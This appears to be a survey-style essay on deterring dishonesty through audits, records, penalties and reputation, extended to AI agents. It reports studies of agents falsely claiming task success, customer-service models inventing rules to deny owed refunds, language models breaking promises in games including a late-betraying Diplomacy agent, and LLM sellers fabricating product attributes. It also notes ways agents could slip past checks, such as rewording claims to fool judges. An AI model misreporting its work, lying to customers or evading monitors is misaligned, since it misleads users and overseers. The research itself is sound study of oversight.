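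A borrower who earned 60 or 100 pays 50 in either case, so gains nothing by reporting one as the other. Reporting 20 would save 30, but it triggers a check that exposes the lie. A borrower who really earned 20 has no reason to claim more, because they would then owe 50. Nobody gains by lying, even though the lender checks the accounts only in bad years. If one year in ten is bad, the lender pays for verification one year in ten. Townsend offered this as one explanation for why so many loans are simple debts instead of contracts whose payments vary with circumstances.

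Like the auditor, the lender is tempted to stop checking, because every borrower who reports a bad year under this contract is telling the truth. If the lender does stop, borrowers will start to lie. The inspections also burden only honest people who have had bad luck. If a borrower caught lying loses 50 in all, the lender can ease both problems by promising to check a random 61% of low reports. The expected loss from lying is then 0.61 × 50 = 30.5, slightly more than the 30 that a lie would save.

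This works only if the auditor knows which reports benefit the person making them. For taxes that is usually clear, since people gain by declaring less income or claiming more deductions. It was not clear in the grid experiment, where the relay gained by overstating some cells and understating others, so the coordinator would have had to check both high and low values.

### When the witness helps the liar

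A firm and an employee can agree to report only half the employee's salary and share the tax they save. Yaniv pointed out in 1992 that third-party reporting cannot help enforcement if employers and employees can collude in this way. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez start from his argument and ask why such schemes fail in large firms.

Their explanation combines the number of employees with the need for paperwork. A large firm needs accurate accounts and payroll records to run, and many employees see them, any of whom can give them to the government. An employee may do so after a quarrel with the employer, a new recruit may have moral objections, and someone may let the truth slip to an inspector by accident. If the government pays whistleblowers, an employee may also report the firm for the money, and the firm cannot hold its staff to a promise of silence.

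Suppose each employee has a 1% chance per year of exposing the scheme, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5% in a firm of five and over 99% in a firm of 500. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50 for each person involved, cheating becomes unprofitable once the firm has 23 employees, even if the government audits nobody. The records matter as much as the number of employees, because without them an employee who came forward would have only their own word against the firm's.

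Kleven, Kreiner and Saez compare tax revenue in 72 countries and trace it over about a century in 14 rich ones. Richer countries collect a larger share of their income in tax, and the whole difference comes from taxes that rely on information from third parties. Compliance is also higher where firms are larger. These are correlations, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so comparisons within a country are stronger evidence. Kumler, Verhoogen and Frias, for example, find that third-party enforcement of payroll taxes in Mexico works better with larger firms. Small family businesses remain hard to tax even in the richest countries.

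### Copied agents and agents with nothing to lose

The protection a large firm offers depends on its employees being different people. Suppose a company replaces 500 employees with 500 copies of one language model, and the model has a 1% chance of exposing a fraud. If all the copies react in the same way, the chance of exposure is still 1%. If each copy decides independently, it is about 99%. The true chance probably lies between the two, because copies that see different documents and whose answers vary somewhat at random will not agree perfectly, but we can't work out where it lies from the number of copies alone.

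Using one copy of an agent to vouch for another has the same weakness. For an employer and an employee to commit fraud together, one has to propose it to the other and they have to agree on how to split the proceeds, so either can refuse. Two copies may not need to agree on anything, because whatever leads one to make a false report can lead the other to confirm it.

Records transfer to the case of software agents better than witnesses do. A bank's report is useful because the bank made the payment, keeps its own accounts and gets no share of the tax a customer evades. A payment service or database can provide the same kind of check on a software agent, provided that the agent can't alter the entries and whoever runs it gains nothing from the agent's lies.

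Ishikawa and Fontanari assume that the penalty exceeds the gain, but an agent that owns nothing may not have that much to lose. If the gain g is 10 and the agent can lose only 5, the formula gives an audit rate of 10/5 = 2, which is impossible. Even if the auditor caught the agent every time, it would come out 5 ahead.

The system can at least hold back payment until it has checked the report. A liar who is caught then loses the whole gain, so F equals g. But the deterrence condition then requires p = 1 and q = 0, so the system must check every profitable report without error. If even one lie in a hundred goes undetected, the agent gains on average by lying, because it loses nothing by trying.

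A deposit like the stake in Cochinescu's ledger covers the shortfall. With g = 10 and no false alarms, the agent must deposit 40 if an auditor examines 20% of reports, but only about 0.53 if checks against outside records catch 95% of lies.

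## AI agents' claims of success checked against the record

A language-model agent usually ends a job with a message about what it has done. An airline's agent may write that it has changed a booking and refunded $686 when the airline's database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this a false success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analyses 339 claims that coding agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. The sample excludes false claims that no user noticed.

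### Running the grader again

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) automatically checked the claims agents made at the end of their work. They used 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional jobs in which a script, the grader, compares the agent's output with an expert's answer. Five agents, each running on a different model, attempted every task once.

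For each attempt, a pattern-matching program checked whether the agent claimed success in its final message. The researchers then ran the task's grader again on the saved output. They counted a claim of success as false if the new run showed a failure.

The grader was run again because the recorded scores could be wrong. For each model, one or two attempts recorded as failures passed on re-grading. If an agent claimed success on one of these, the claim was true, but checking it against the recorded score would have marked it false. Between two and nine recorded passes per model failed on re-grading, and a false claim of success on one of these would have been marked true. The first kind of error raises the false alarm rate q, and the second lowers the detection rate p.

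The researchers could not rerun the grader on 11 of the 108 tasks, so they treated claims of success on those tasks as unconfirmed and excluded the tasks for every agent, leaving 97. This protects honest agents from unproven accusations, but it also makes p zero on those tasks. An agent that could recognise them could falsely claim success every time without risk, much as Danish taxpayers can hide income that nobody else reports.

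A second run also repeats any fault in the grader. An agent that saves the right answers as "result.csv" when the grader expects "results.csv" fails both times. Sediqin and colleagues looked for attempts that had failed only on a formality like this, but the answers were also wrong in every candidate.

The researchers later repeated the study with three newer models. The table shows how many false claims each of the eight models made and how many of those claims concealed a concrete defect, such as a missing file or a wrong value.

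| Model | False claims of success (97 tasks) | With a concrete defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

The remaining false claims were typically exaggerations, in which the agent said that all checks had passed although its own figures already fell short.

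Newer models also falsely claimed success less often on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which has 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on 62.7% of the attempts it had failed, and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol on 31.4%. The rate was 47.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 25.0% for Opus 5.5. None of these agents faced a penalty for a false report, because a benchmark gives a failed attempt the same score whether or not the agent admits the failure.

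The study's headline result is that only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) were fully trustworthy, but few of the others failed because of a false claim. A pass counted as trustworthy if re-grading confirmed it, the agent had worked out its answer instead of copying or inventing it, the closing claim contained no serious falsehood, and five repeat attempts gave consistent results. Only seven passes failed the check on the closing claim. Re-grading did not confirm 34, including ten whose grader could not run again, while 31 failed the check on the answer's source and 20 failed the check on consistency. Some passes failed more than one check. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes met all four checks and 12 failed the check on the closing claim.

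### Judges that read the transcript

Many jobs have no grader, so the usual substitute is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on customer-service conversations where the final state of a database showed what had happened.

The judge scores each claimed success for how likely it is to be false. Advani's measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded 0.65, so even the best judge ranked such pairs wrongly more than a third of the time.

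The judges normally saw the whole conversation, including the database results, and in one version they also saw the full task specification. They still tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success, and they recognised failures more readily when the agent admitted them than when it claimed success. If such a judge decided who got paid, an agent that had failed would be more likely to get paid if it lied about the failure.

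A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise telltale words and word pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. When it flagged one conversation in ten, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of its flags were false alarms, but these made up only about 5% of the genuine successes, which are far more common than false ones. With p = 0.72 and q = 0.05, a penalty of 1.5 times the gain would be enough to deter lying.

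These rates would probably not last if agents had a reason to avoid detection. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the program and the judges each changed their verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent can learn to phrase its claims differently, but its wording doesn't affect whether the database shows a refund.

False successes were also rare in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. They made up only 3% of failures there, compared with 45% in the airline conversations and 48% in the retail ones. Telecom was the only setting where the customer could check, and it produced just 15 false successes, so something else about it may explain the difference.

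### Whether the agent knew

Sediqin and colleagues call a confirmed false claim a "lie", but they note that their check cannot show whether the agent knew it was false. An agent may never have opened the faulty file, or may have relied on another agent's word. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them. If one of those agents wrongly says that the tests passed, Opus 5 may repeat the claim in good faith.

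The log of an agent's actions sometimes helps distinguish dishonesty from ignorance. If the log shows that the agent ran the tests, received an error message and then reported that everything had passed, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The same is true of the exaggerated claims in the first study, which the agent's own figures contradicted. But the log cannot settle the question if the agent did not check its results.

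Another approach is to find out what a model knows before giving it a reason to say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* first asks the repeated neutral questions described earlier, then raises the same matter in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but has not lied.

The same models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether we count their errors or their lies. Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately (rank correlation 0.87) but were less honest under pressure (correlation −0.60).

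*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies the idea to customer service with a benchmark called KnownLieBench. It contains 112 cases in eight areas, including refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. A written rule determines what the customer is entitled to in each. The customer is owed something in 64 of the cases.

The model first receives the rule and the customer's record and states what the customer is owed. The researchers tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. If it answers correctly, the same model then deals with a simulated customer, this time with a private note that the company wants to avoid paying. The note does not mention lying. In one case, a customer asks for a refund to a Visa card after a charging station arrives without its power adapter, and the agent invents a rule that customers closing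 their accounts can have only store credit. A separate language model identifies and quotes false claims, and the researchers count a claim only if they can match the quotation to the agent's own words.

On average, the eighteen models lied in about a quarter of the cases where they had shown they knew the customer was owed something. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half. When the models were told to deny the claim and make up a reason, the average rose to about 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from between 9% and 16% to more than 85%, but GPT-5.5 still never lied.

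Ignorance explains little of this. Models passed the knowledge test in at least 89% of the cases where something was owed, and the researchers discarded the cases where they failed. In a control condition where the models had no reason to mislead, every model with reported results made false claims at most 2.1% of the time.

However, the knowledge test covers only what the customer is owed, and an agent might also invent a fee or deadline. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated the results for fifteen models, counting only lies in conversations where the agent never told the customer about the option they were owed. The average lying rate for agents not instructed to lie fell from 21.9% to 14.7%. Even in those conversations, the counted lie may have been about something other than that option.

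Both benchmarks depend on questions prepared in advance, whose answers the researchers can compare. A client who hires an agent to write new software has no such question to ask. If the client asks afterwards whether the work is sound, the answer is only another self-report, unless the agent is separately rewarded for confessing.

### Penalising every false report or only lies

An oversight system that can re-run the grader but cannot establish what the agent knew could penalise all false reports. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for judging AI systems mainly by whether their statements are true. One reason is that a false statement can do the same harm whether or not the system believes it. Another is that a developer could evade a rule about beliefs by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify.

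A rule against lying could also reward self-deception. If a system gains from saying something false and is penalized only when it disbelieves what it says, training may lead it to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". Advani found something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate in the customer-service tests. Its written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Such reasoning may not reflect what the model believes, but it would make a lie very hard to prove.

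Responsibility for a false report can also be divided among agents. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other employees know to be false, and an agent may do the same with a report it receives from another agent. A client that penalises the false report does not have to find out which agents knew.

The main objection is that penalising every false claim of success punishes honest mistakes, and that agents will avoid the penalty by claiming as little as possible. Suppose a client pays 10 more for a job that an agent reports as finished than for one it reports as unfinished or uncertain. The client re-grades half of the jobs reported as finished, the grader makes no mistakes, and the penalty F is 60. If the client penalises only lies, it must also prove that the agent knew its claim was false. Suppose the client can prove this from the log for two-fifths of the lies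 it examines, and the log never wrongly implicates an honest agent. The last two columns show what an agent gains on average by claiming success.

| Agent claiming success | Chance that the claim is false | Every false claim penalised | Only proven lies penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the work failed | 100% | −20 | −2 |
| Skipped the tests | 50% | −5 | +10 |
| Ran every test on a very hard job | 50% | −5 | +10 |
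| Ran every test on a routine job | 10% | +7 | +10 |

Penalising only lies and penalising every false claim both deter lying if the penalty is large enough. Penalising only lies spares honest agents, but it also lets an agent skip the tests and claim success every time, since nobody can prove that it knew of a failure. This rule needs a penalty above 50 to deter lying, because the client catches and convicts only one liar in five. Penalising every false claim requires a penalty above only 20, which matters when agents have little to lose.

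The objection is right about the very hard job. The agent did everything it could, but it would still lose 5 on average by claiming success, so it will report that it is uncertain. Agents stop claiming success when their chance of being wrong exceeds g/(pF), which is one third in the example. A larger penalty lowers that threshold. Above 200, even the agent on the routine job would stop claiming success, although it is right nine times out of ten. A client that wants useful reports should therefore set the penalty no higher than it needs to.

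Evans and colleagues accept part of the objection and would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, those that an AI system of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. Evaluators could judge this by comparing the statement with what similar systems would say in the same situation. An agent that skipped the tests would be negligent if similar agents would have run them and found the fault, but one that ran every test would not be negligent if similar agents would also have missed the fault. The comparison ignores the particular agent's ability because companies could otherwise escape blame by using weak agents.

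They would also let a system stay silent or express doubt. Agents might then hedge every statement, but Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that speak plainly. In the example, the extra 10 for a definite claim gives agents a reason to speak plainly.

Judging negligence is harder when all the agents used for comparison have the same incentive to exaggerate. The first five agents that Sediqin and colleagues tested made false claims on 36% of tasks, so a standard based on typical behaviour would have excused many of these claims. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could train their own systems for comparison, although this would be expensive for many kinds of work.

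A small training experiment with KnownLieBench gives some support for relying on the record. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on those of its own conversations in which the customer received what they were owed. The model's rate of lying when it had a reason to mislead fell from 51% to 40%. When they selected conversations that a judging model had labelled free of lies, the rate went from 47% to 45%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The comparison involved one model and two training runs per method, and it tested selecting good examples rather than imposing a penalty.

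## Broken promises in Diplomacy and other repeated games

On Friday, anyone can see whether Avi has delivered the plums it promised Bob, but Singh's record of commitments includes no penalty if Avi breaks the promise. If it does, and the two agents expect to deal with each other again, Bob can punish Avi by refusing to trust it next time.

### What a broken promise costs later

Suppose being trusted is worth b to an agent in every round, perhaps because others coordinate their plans with it. The agent can gain g once by breaking a promise, after which nobody trusts it again. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. A δ below 1 may reflect impatience or the chance that the game will end before the next round.

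The agent loses b in the next round, which is worth δb to it now. The loss in the round after that is worth δ²b, and so on. Together the losses come to

δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ)

so breaking the promise is not worthwhile if

g ≤ δb/(1 − δ).

With b = 2 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18, so the agent keeps a promise if breaking it would gain less than 18. With δ = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.5 × 2/0.5 = 2, because an agent with a 50% chance of another round each time can expect only one more round, compared with nine for an agent with a 90% chance.

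In repeated games, the prospect of losing other players' trust deters dishonesty as the penalty F does, but nobody has to collect anything. It can deter even an agent without money, unless that agent can return under a new name.

The formula assumes that the others notice every broken promise and never accuse an honest agent. With a detection rate of p and a false alarm rate of q in each round, the limit becomes

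δ(p − q)b/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

With b = 2 and δ = 0.9 again, the limit falls from 18 to 9 if the others notice only half of all broken promises. If they notice all of them but also wrongly accuse an honest agent in 5% of rounds, it falls to about 11.8, because an agent that expects to lose its reputation by mistake eventually has less reason to protect it.

A known last round removes the threat. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, an agent has no later rounds to lose, so it breaks any promise it gains by breaking. The others foresee this and won't trust it in the tenth round, however it behaves in the ninth. Keeping a promise in the ninth therefore earns it nothing, so it breaks that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it crucial that players do not know when the repetition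 ends.

The others must also be willing to carry out the threat. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a sufficiently high δ can sustain cooperation through a grim trigger strategy. Everyone cooperates until somebody fails to, and from then on everyone acts as they would in a single-round game. Carrying out this threat requires no self-sacrifice, because acting selfishly is each player's best reply once the others do it. For the same reason, never cooperating is also an equilibrium, so a high δ doesn't guarantee that agents will keep their promises.

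### Agreements in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, each player tries to capture most of the supply centres on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before every turn and then all move at the same time. The rules let them break any agreement, and people often do.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with programs that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by trial and error. They let pairs of these programs make deals about the next turn. In one version, two players could agree to a peace, under which neither would enter the other's territory or help anyone else do so. In another, they could agree on the exact moves both would make. The programs chose deals by simulating how the next turn might go with and without each deal.

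When everyone kept their deals, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and those that could agree only on peace won up to 1.56 times as often.

The researchers then introduced agents that broke their deals. A "Simple Deviator" made a deal and then chose its move as though the deal didn't exist. A "Conditional Deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the deal and looked for the move that best exploited this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word, and even Simple Deviators were well ahead.

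Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. One kind of agent refused to make any more deals with a player that had broken a deal with it. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups eliminated it. Another kind, the "Sanctioning Agent", went on the attack. It normally chose moves that raised its own chance of winning, V<sub>i</sub>, but after player j broke a deal with it, it chose moves that maximised

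V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>

so that reducing j's chance of winning counted as much as improving its own. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

Those deviators broke a deal whenever they saw even a slight advantage in doing so, which provoked retaliation early in the game. The researchers therefore built a more patient one, the "Learned Deviator". It kept every deal until the immediate gain from breaking one was above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers then searched for the thresholds with which it won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

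The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace deals and 99.7% of its deals on exact moves. In games where it broke a peace deal, it did so on turn 82 of 101 on average. It won 53% of those games, but it broke deals when its opponents were weak, so it might have won many of them anyway. Over all games, it won 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace deals and 1.0% more often with deals on exact moves.

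Human Diplomacy players tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. This fits the repeated-game condition well. Late in a game, few turns remain and the victims have few armies with which to retaliate, so the future loss from a betrayal shrinks and a large gain can exceed it. An agent that behaved this way would look almost perfectly honest in a count of kept promises, because the count gives a routine promise the same weight as the one that decides the game.

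Conditions in the experiment favoured deterrence. Moves were public and deals were precise, so an agent could tell with certainty whether its partner had broken a deal. The Learned Deviator was also limited to choosing when to turn on the others, and a more flexible program might have found a better way to cheat.

A Sanctioning Agent also gave up some of its own chance of winning when it punished a deviator. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to equilibrium but not at it. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start to break deals themselves. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents might help, because an agent that betrayed the others at the end of one game would have to face them in the next.

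### Promises with no future at stake

Language models can make promises in ordinary words, and nobody has to program them to keep or break those promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* shows how they behave in one-round games, where δ is zero and a model cannot be punished later for breaking its promise. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same temptations.

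Across all nine models in the study, agents broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. The lowest rate was 29.4%, for Qwen3-30B. The models took 72.9% of opportunities to break a promise when doing so would benefit the agent without hurting the group, but 38.4% when it would benefit the agent at the group's expense. Many models therefore held back from profitable lies that would have harmed others, even though they faced no penalty.

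Some broken promises did not benefit the agent. When an agent could help the group but not itself by breaking its promise, it did so 27.7% of the time. When it could break a promise in a way that helped neither itself nor the group, it did so 19.3% of the time. Some of these were probably miscalculations, since they were common in games where agents had to work out whether a total would cross a threshold. A penalty set just above the gain from lying does little to stop an agent from breaking promises by mistake.

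### Ten rounds with the same partners

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended move and announcement. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each hearing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent chose its actual move in private.

After each round, the agents saw everyone's announcements, moves and earnings. They rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and these ratings appeared in their instructions for the next round. The instructions omitted the number of rounds, so the agents could not reason backward from a known last round.

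The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first and tenth rounds when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (diners split the bill equally) | 90 → 92 | 100 → 21 | 96 → 98 |
| El Farol Bar (the bar is fun only if fewer than half go) | 46 → 43 | 39 → 27 | 100 → 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons (too large a catch ruins the lake) | 86 → 71 | 95 → 41 | 31 → 7 |
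| Volunteer's Dilemma (everyone loses unless someone volunteers) | 10 → 33 | 60 → 58 | 98 → 70 |
| Public Goods (a shared pool grows, but contributing is costly) | 97 → 5 | 100 → 8 | 89 → 90 |
| Weakest Link (pay depends on whoever makes the least effort) | 57 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 10 |

Over all ten rounds, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game, the rate fell from about 70% in the first round to 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. Most of the drop therefore came right after the agents first saw one another's conduct.

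Some agents became honest without becoming cooperative. In Public Goods, each agent starts with 5 tokens and earns 5 if nobody contributes, or 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. Claude's average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 as it broke fewer promises, so its agents were contributing more. GPT's agents also stopped breaking promises, but they were open about contributing almost nothing and earned an average of only 5.03 in the last round.

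The difference is even clearer in the Diner's Dilemma, where each of the five agents earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Whatever the others do, an agent gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. With g = 3.8 and b = 1, the prospect of future losses can keep everyone ordering the cheap dish only if δ is at least about 0.79.

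Claude's agents all promised to order the cheap dish in the first round, then ordered the expensive one. In the second round, the memory of past lies deterred false promises but made nobody better off. The agents broke only 6% of their announcements because they had mostly stopped promising the cheap dish, but they still ordered the expensive one and still earned 2.00.

GPT's agents kept promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one for all ten rounds. They evidently remembered the lies, since they rated one another's trustworthiness barely above 1, but their announcements didn't change. Once nobody believes an agent's promises, b is zero, so the agent loses nothing by breaking another.

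Llama's agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game, but in the opposite direction. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned each of them 2.99. Penalizing every broken announcement would have punished the only group that cooperated.

GPT grew less honest in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to rely on others to volunteer. A record of past conduct also helps agents that want to take advantage of reliable partners.

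### Whether the agents planned to lie

Shi and colleagues used the private plans to check whether agents intended to break their promises from the start. They counted a broken promise as "premeditated" if the plan already gave one action to announce and a different one to take, and the agent followed it. Almost all of GPT's broken promises were premeditated in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% were in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where GPT usually departed from its plan after hearing the other agents.

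Shi and colleagues stress that this is "self-reported premeditation". The model wrote its plan on request, and the plan may not reflect the process that led to its choice. They also warn against treating their rates as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive. In addition, the instructions for the later stages repeated the agent's plan back to it, so some of the match between plans and actions may come from models following the plan in their instructions.

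*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* gives a very different impression of what models intend. Its researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and rate how far each agent acknowledged breaking its promise. Most models usually showed little or no sign of noticing. But the models had not chosen their promises, and the researchers asked them only to explain their move briefly, whereas an agent that must write down both what it will say and what it will do has to state any difference between the two.

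The plans matter only to someone who wants to punish deliberate deception and excuse a change of mind.

### Groups that mix different models

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group, as happens when different companies' agents meet. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The gaps widened when the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else.

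Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own behaviour to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the others promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it too and pays for the expensive dishes they order instead.

This explanation fits the groups with four GPT agents, which broke 79% of their announcements when the Llama agent spoke first. It is less convincing for the groups with four Claude agents, which broke only 14%. These agents must usually have announced the expensive dish. The Llama agent came to trust them more, raising its average rating from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the later ones. In all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish although the others had announced the expensive one. Llama may simply have tended to order the cheap dish whatever it heard.

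The disadvantage also depended on which models played together. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents. A company that combines models from several suppliers therefore can't predict the result from how each model behaves in groups of the same model, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination.

GPT and Claude earned 2.00 each when they played together because both always ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues report that both models promised the cheap dish at first but were announcing their real orders by the fourth round. The averages over ten rounds suggest that this shift to honest announcements depended on which model was in the majority. With four Claude agents and one GPT agent, the Claude agents broke 10% of their announcements and the GPT agent broke 21%. With four GPT agents and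 one Claude agent, the rates were 66% and 44%.

### When agents can look up past lies

Agents in these experiments saw the broken promises for themselves. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to give agents a summary of how truthful each neighbour has been. In the game, 20 agents, all running on gpt-5-mini, build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The researchers also misled the agents into thinking they could restore it.

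Each turn, an agent could declare whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. Agents acted differently from what they had declared 44% of the time even without permission to lie, and 65% of the time when the instructions allowed lying. The researchers call all of these lies, although some agents may have changed their plans as the situation developed.

Most false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

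Giving agents the summary of past truthfulness barely changed the overall rate of false declarations, but it made these rare betrayals even rarer. The share of games that ended in extinction fell from 13% to zero, although the number of attacks hardly changed. The summary therefore discouraged the kind of lie that most harms a trusting neighbour. A neighbour that prepares for an attack that never comes loses much less and has little reason to retaliate. So many agents made false declarations that a poor record may also have done little to distinguish any one of them. Every agent ran on the same small model, so other models might respond differently.

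Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The agents made no promises, so the study measures cooperation rather than honesty, but it also tests how agents use a record of others' past behaviour. In one condition, two or three agents played the same game together repeatedly. In others, each agent met new partners every round and saw a record of those partners' recent behaviour. The longer version of this record also included the behaviour of the partners' own previous partners.

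Two further conditions relied on commitments. In one, agents could delegate their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. In the other, they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each of them did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table gives average earnings over four games, on a scale where 0 means nobody cooperates and 1 means everyone does. The last column shows results from a simulation in which the more successful models become more common over time. Tewolde and colleagues did not run this simulation for the conditions with changing partners.

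| Condition | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partners every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, short record | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, longer record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Here g = 1 and b = 1. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, which gives a limit of 4, so future cooperation was worth four times as much as the gain from defecting once. In theory, this δ was also high enough to sustain cooperation between strangers who could see each other's records.

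The models did not use the records to reward good behaviour. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent has no reason to keep a clean record if doing so earns it no better treatment than having no record.

A short record can also be unfair, because it does not distinguish an agent that cheats from one that defects to punish a cheat. The longer record was supposed to solve this problem, but cooperation was slightly lower with it, a difference within the margin of error. The models cooperated more when they were shown fewer past rounds, perhaps because they handle long histories badly. They had to interpret the raw records themselves, whereas an online marketplace can turn such records into a score.

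Contracts worked best among the original mix of models because they change what a player gains by defecting. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Cooperating then earns a player 2 whatever the other does, and defecting earns only 1. This works even in a single round between strangers, but someone must be able to see what each player did and make the defector pay.

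## An online marketplace that sees only customers' complaints

An online marketplace often can't tell which of its sellers are cheating. If a seller describes a jacket as fully waterproof, the marketplace has only the seller's word for it. The marketplace sees only complaints, but some misled customers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace with language models as the sellers. The products came from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, and 30 sellers competed in each market. The researchers could compare every listing with the product's full record, but the platform could not, and its only means of deterring dishonesty was a penalty based on customers' complaints.

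### Sellers that ignored instructions to be honest

The sellers ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each saw its rivals' listings and some of its product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. The fabrication rate is the share of the claims a seller added that the full record did not support. A correct guess about an unseen attribute did not count as fabrication. The rate therefore measures false claims, some of which may have been hopeful guesses instead of lies.

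Sellers fabricated attributes at rates of 63% to 80% when their instructions told them to list only genuine ones but also put them under competitive pressure. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict rule and an appeal to ethics. Sellers ordered to beat their competitors at all costs fabricated at rates of 43% to 93% with these instructions, compared with 82% to 99% without any. Only a warning about complaints and lost reputation made much difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini (48%) and Gemini (43%).

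These sellers had conflicting instructions. One version of the competitive pressure ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to include the request for honesty. The rates are for cases where a seller's owner wants sales above all else, which is when a platform most needs a penalty.

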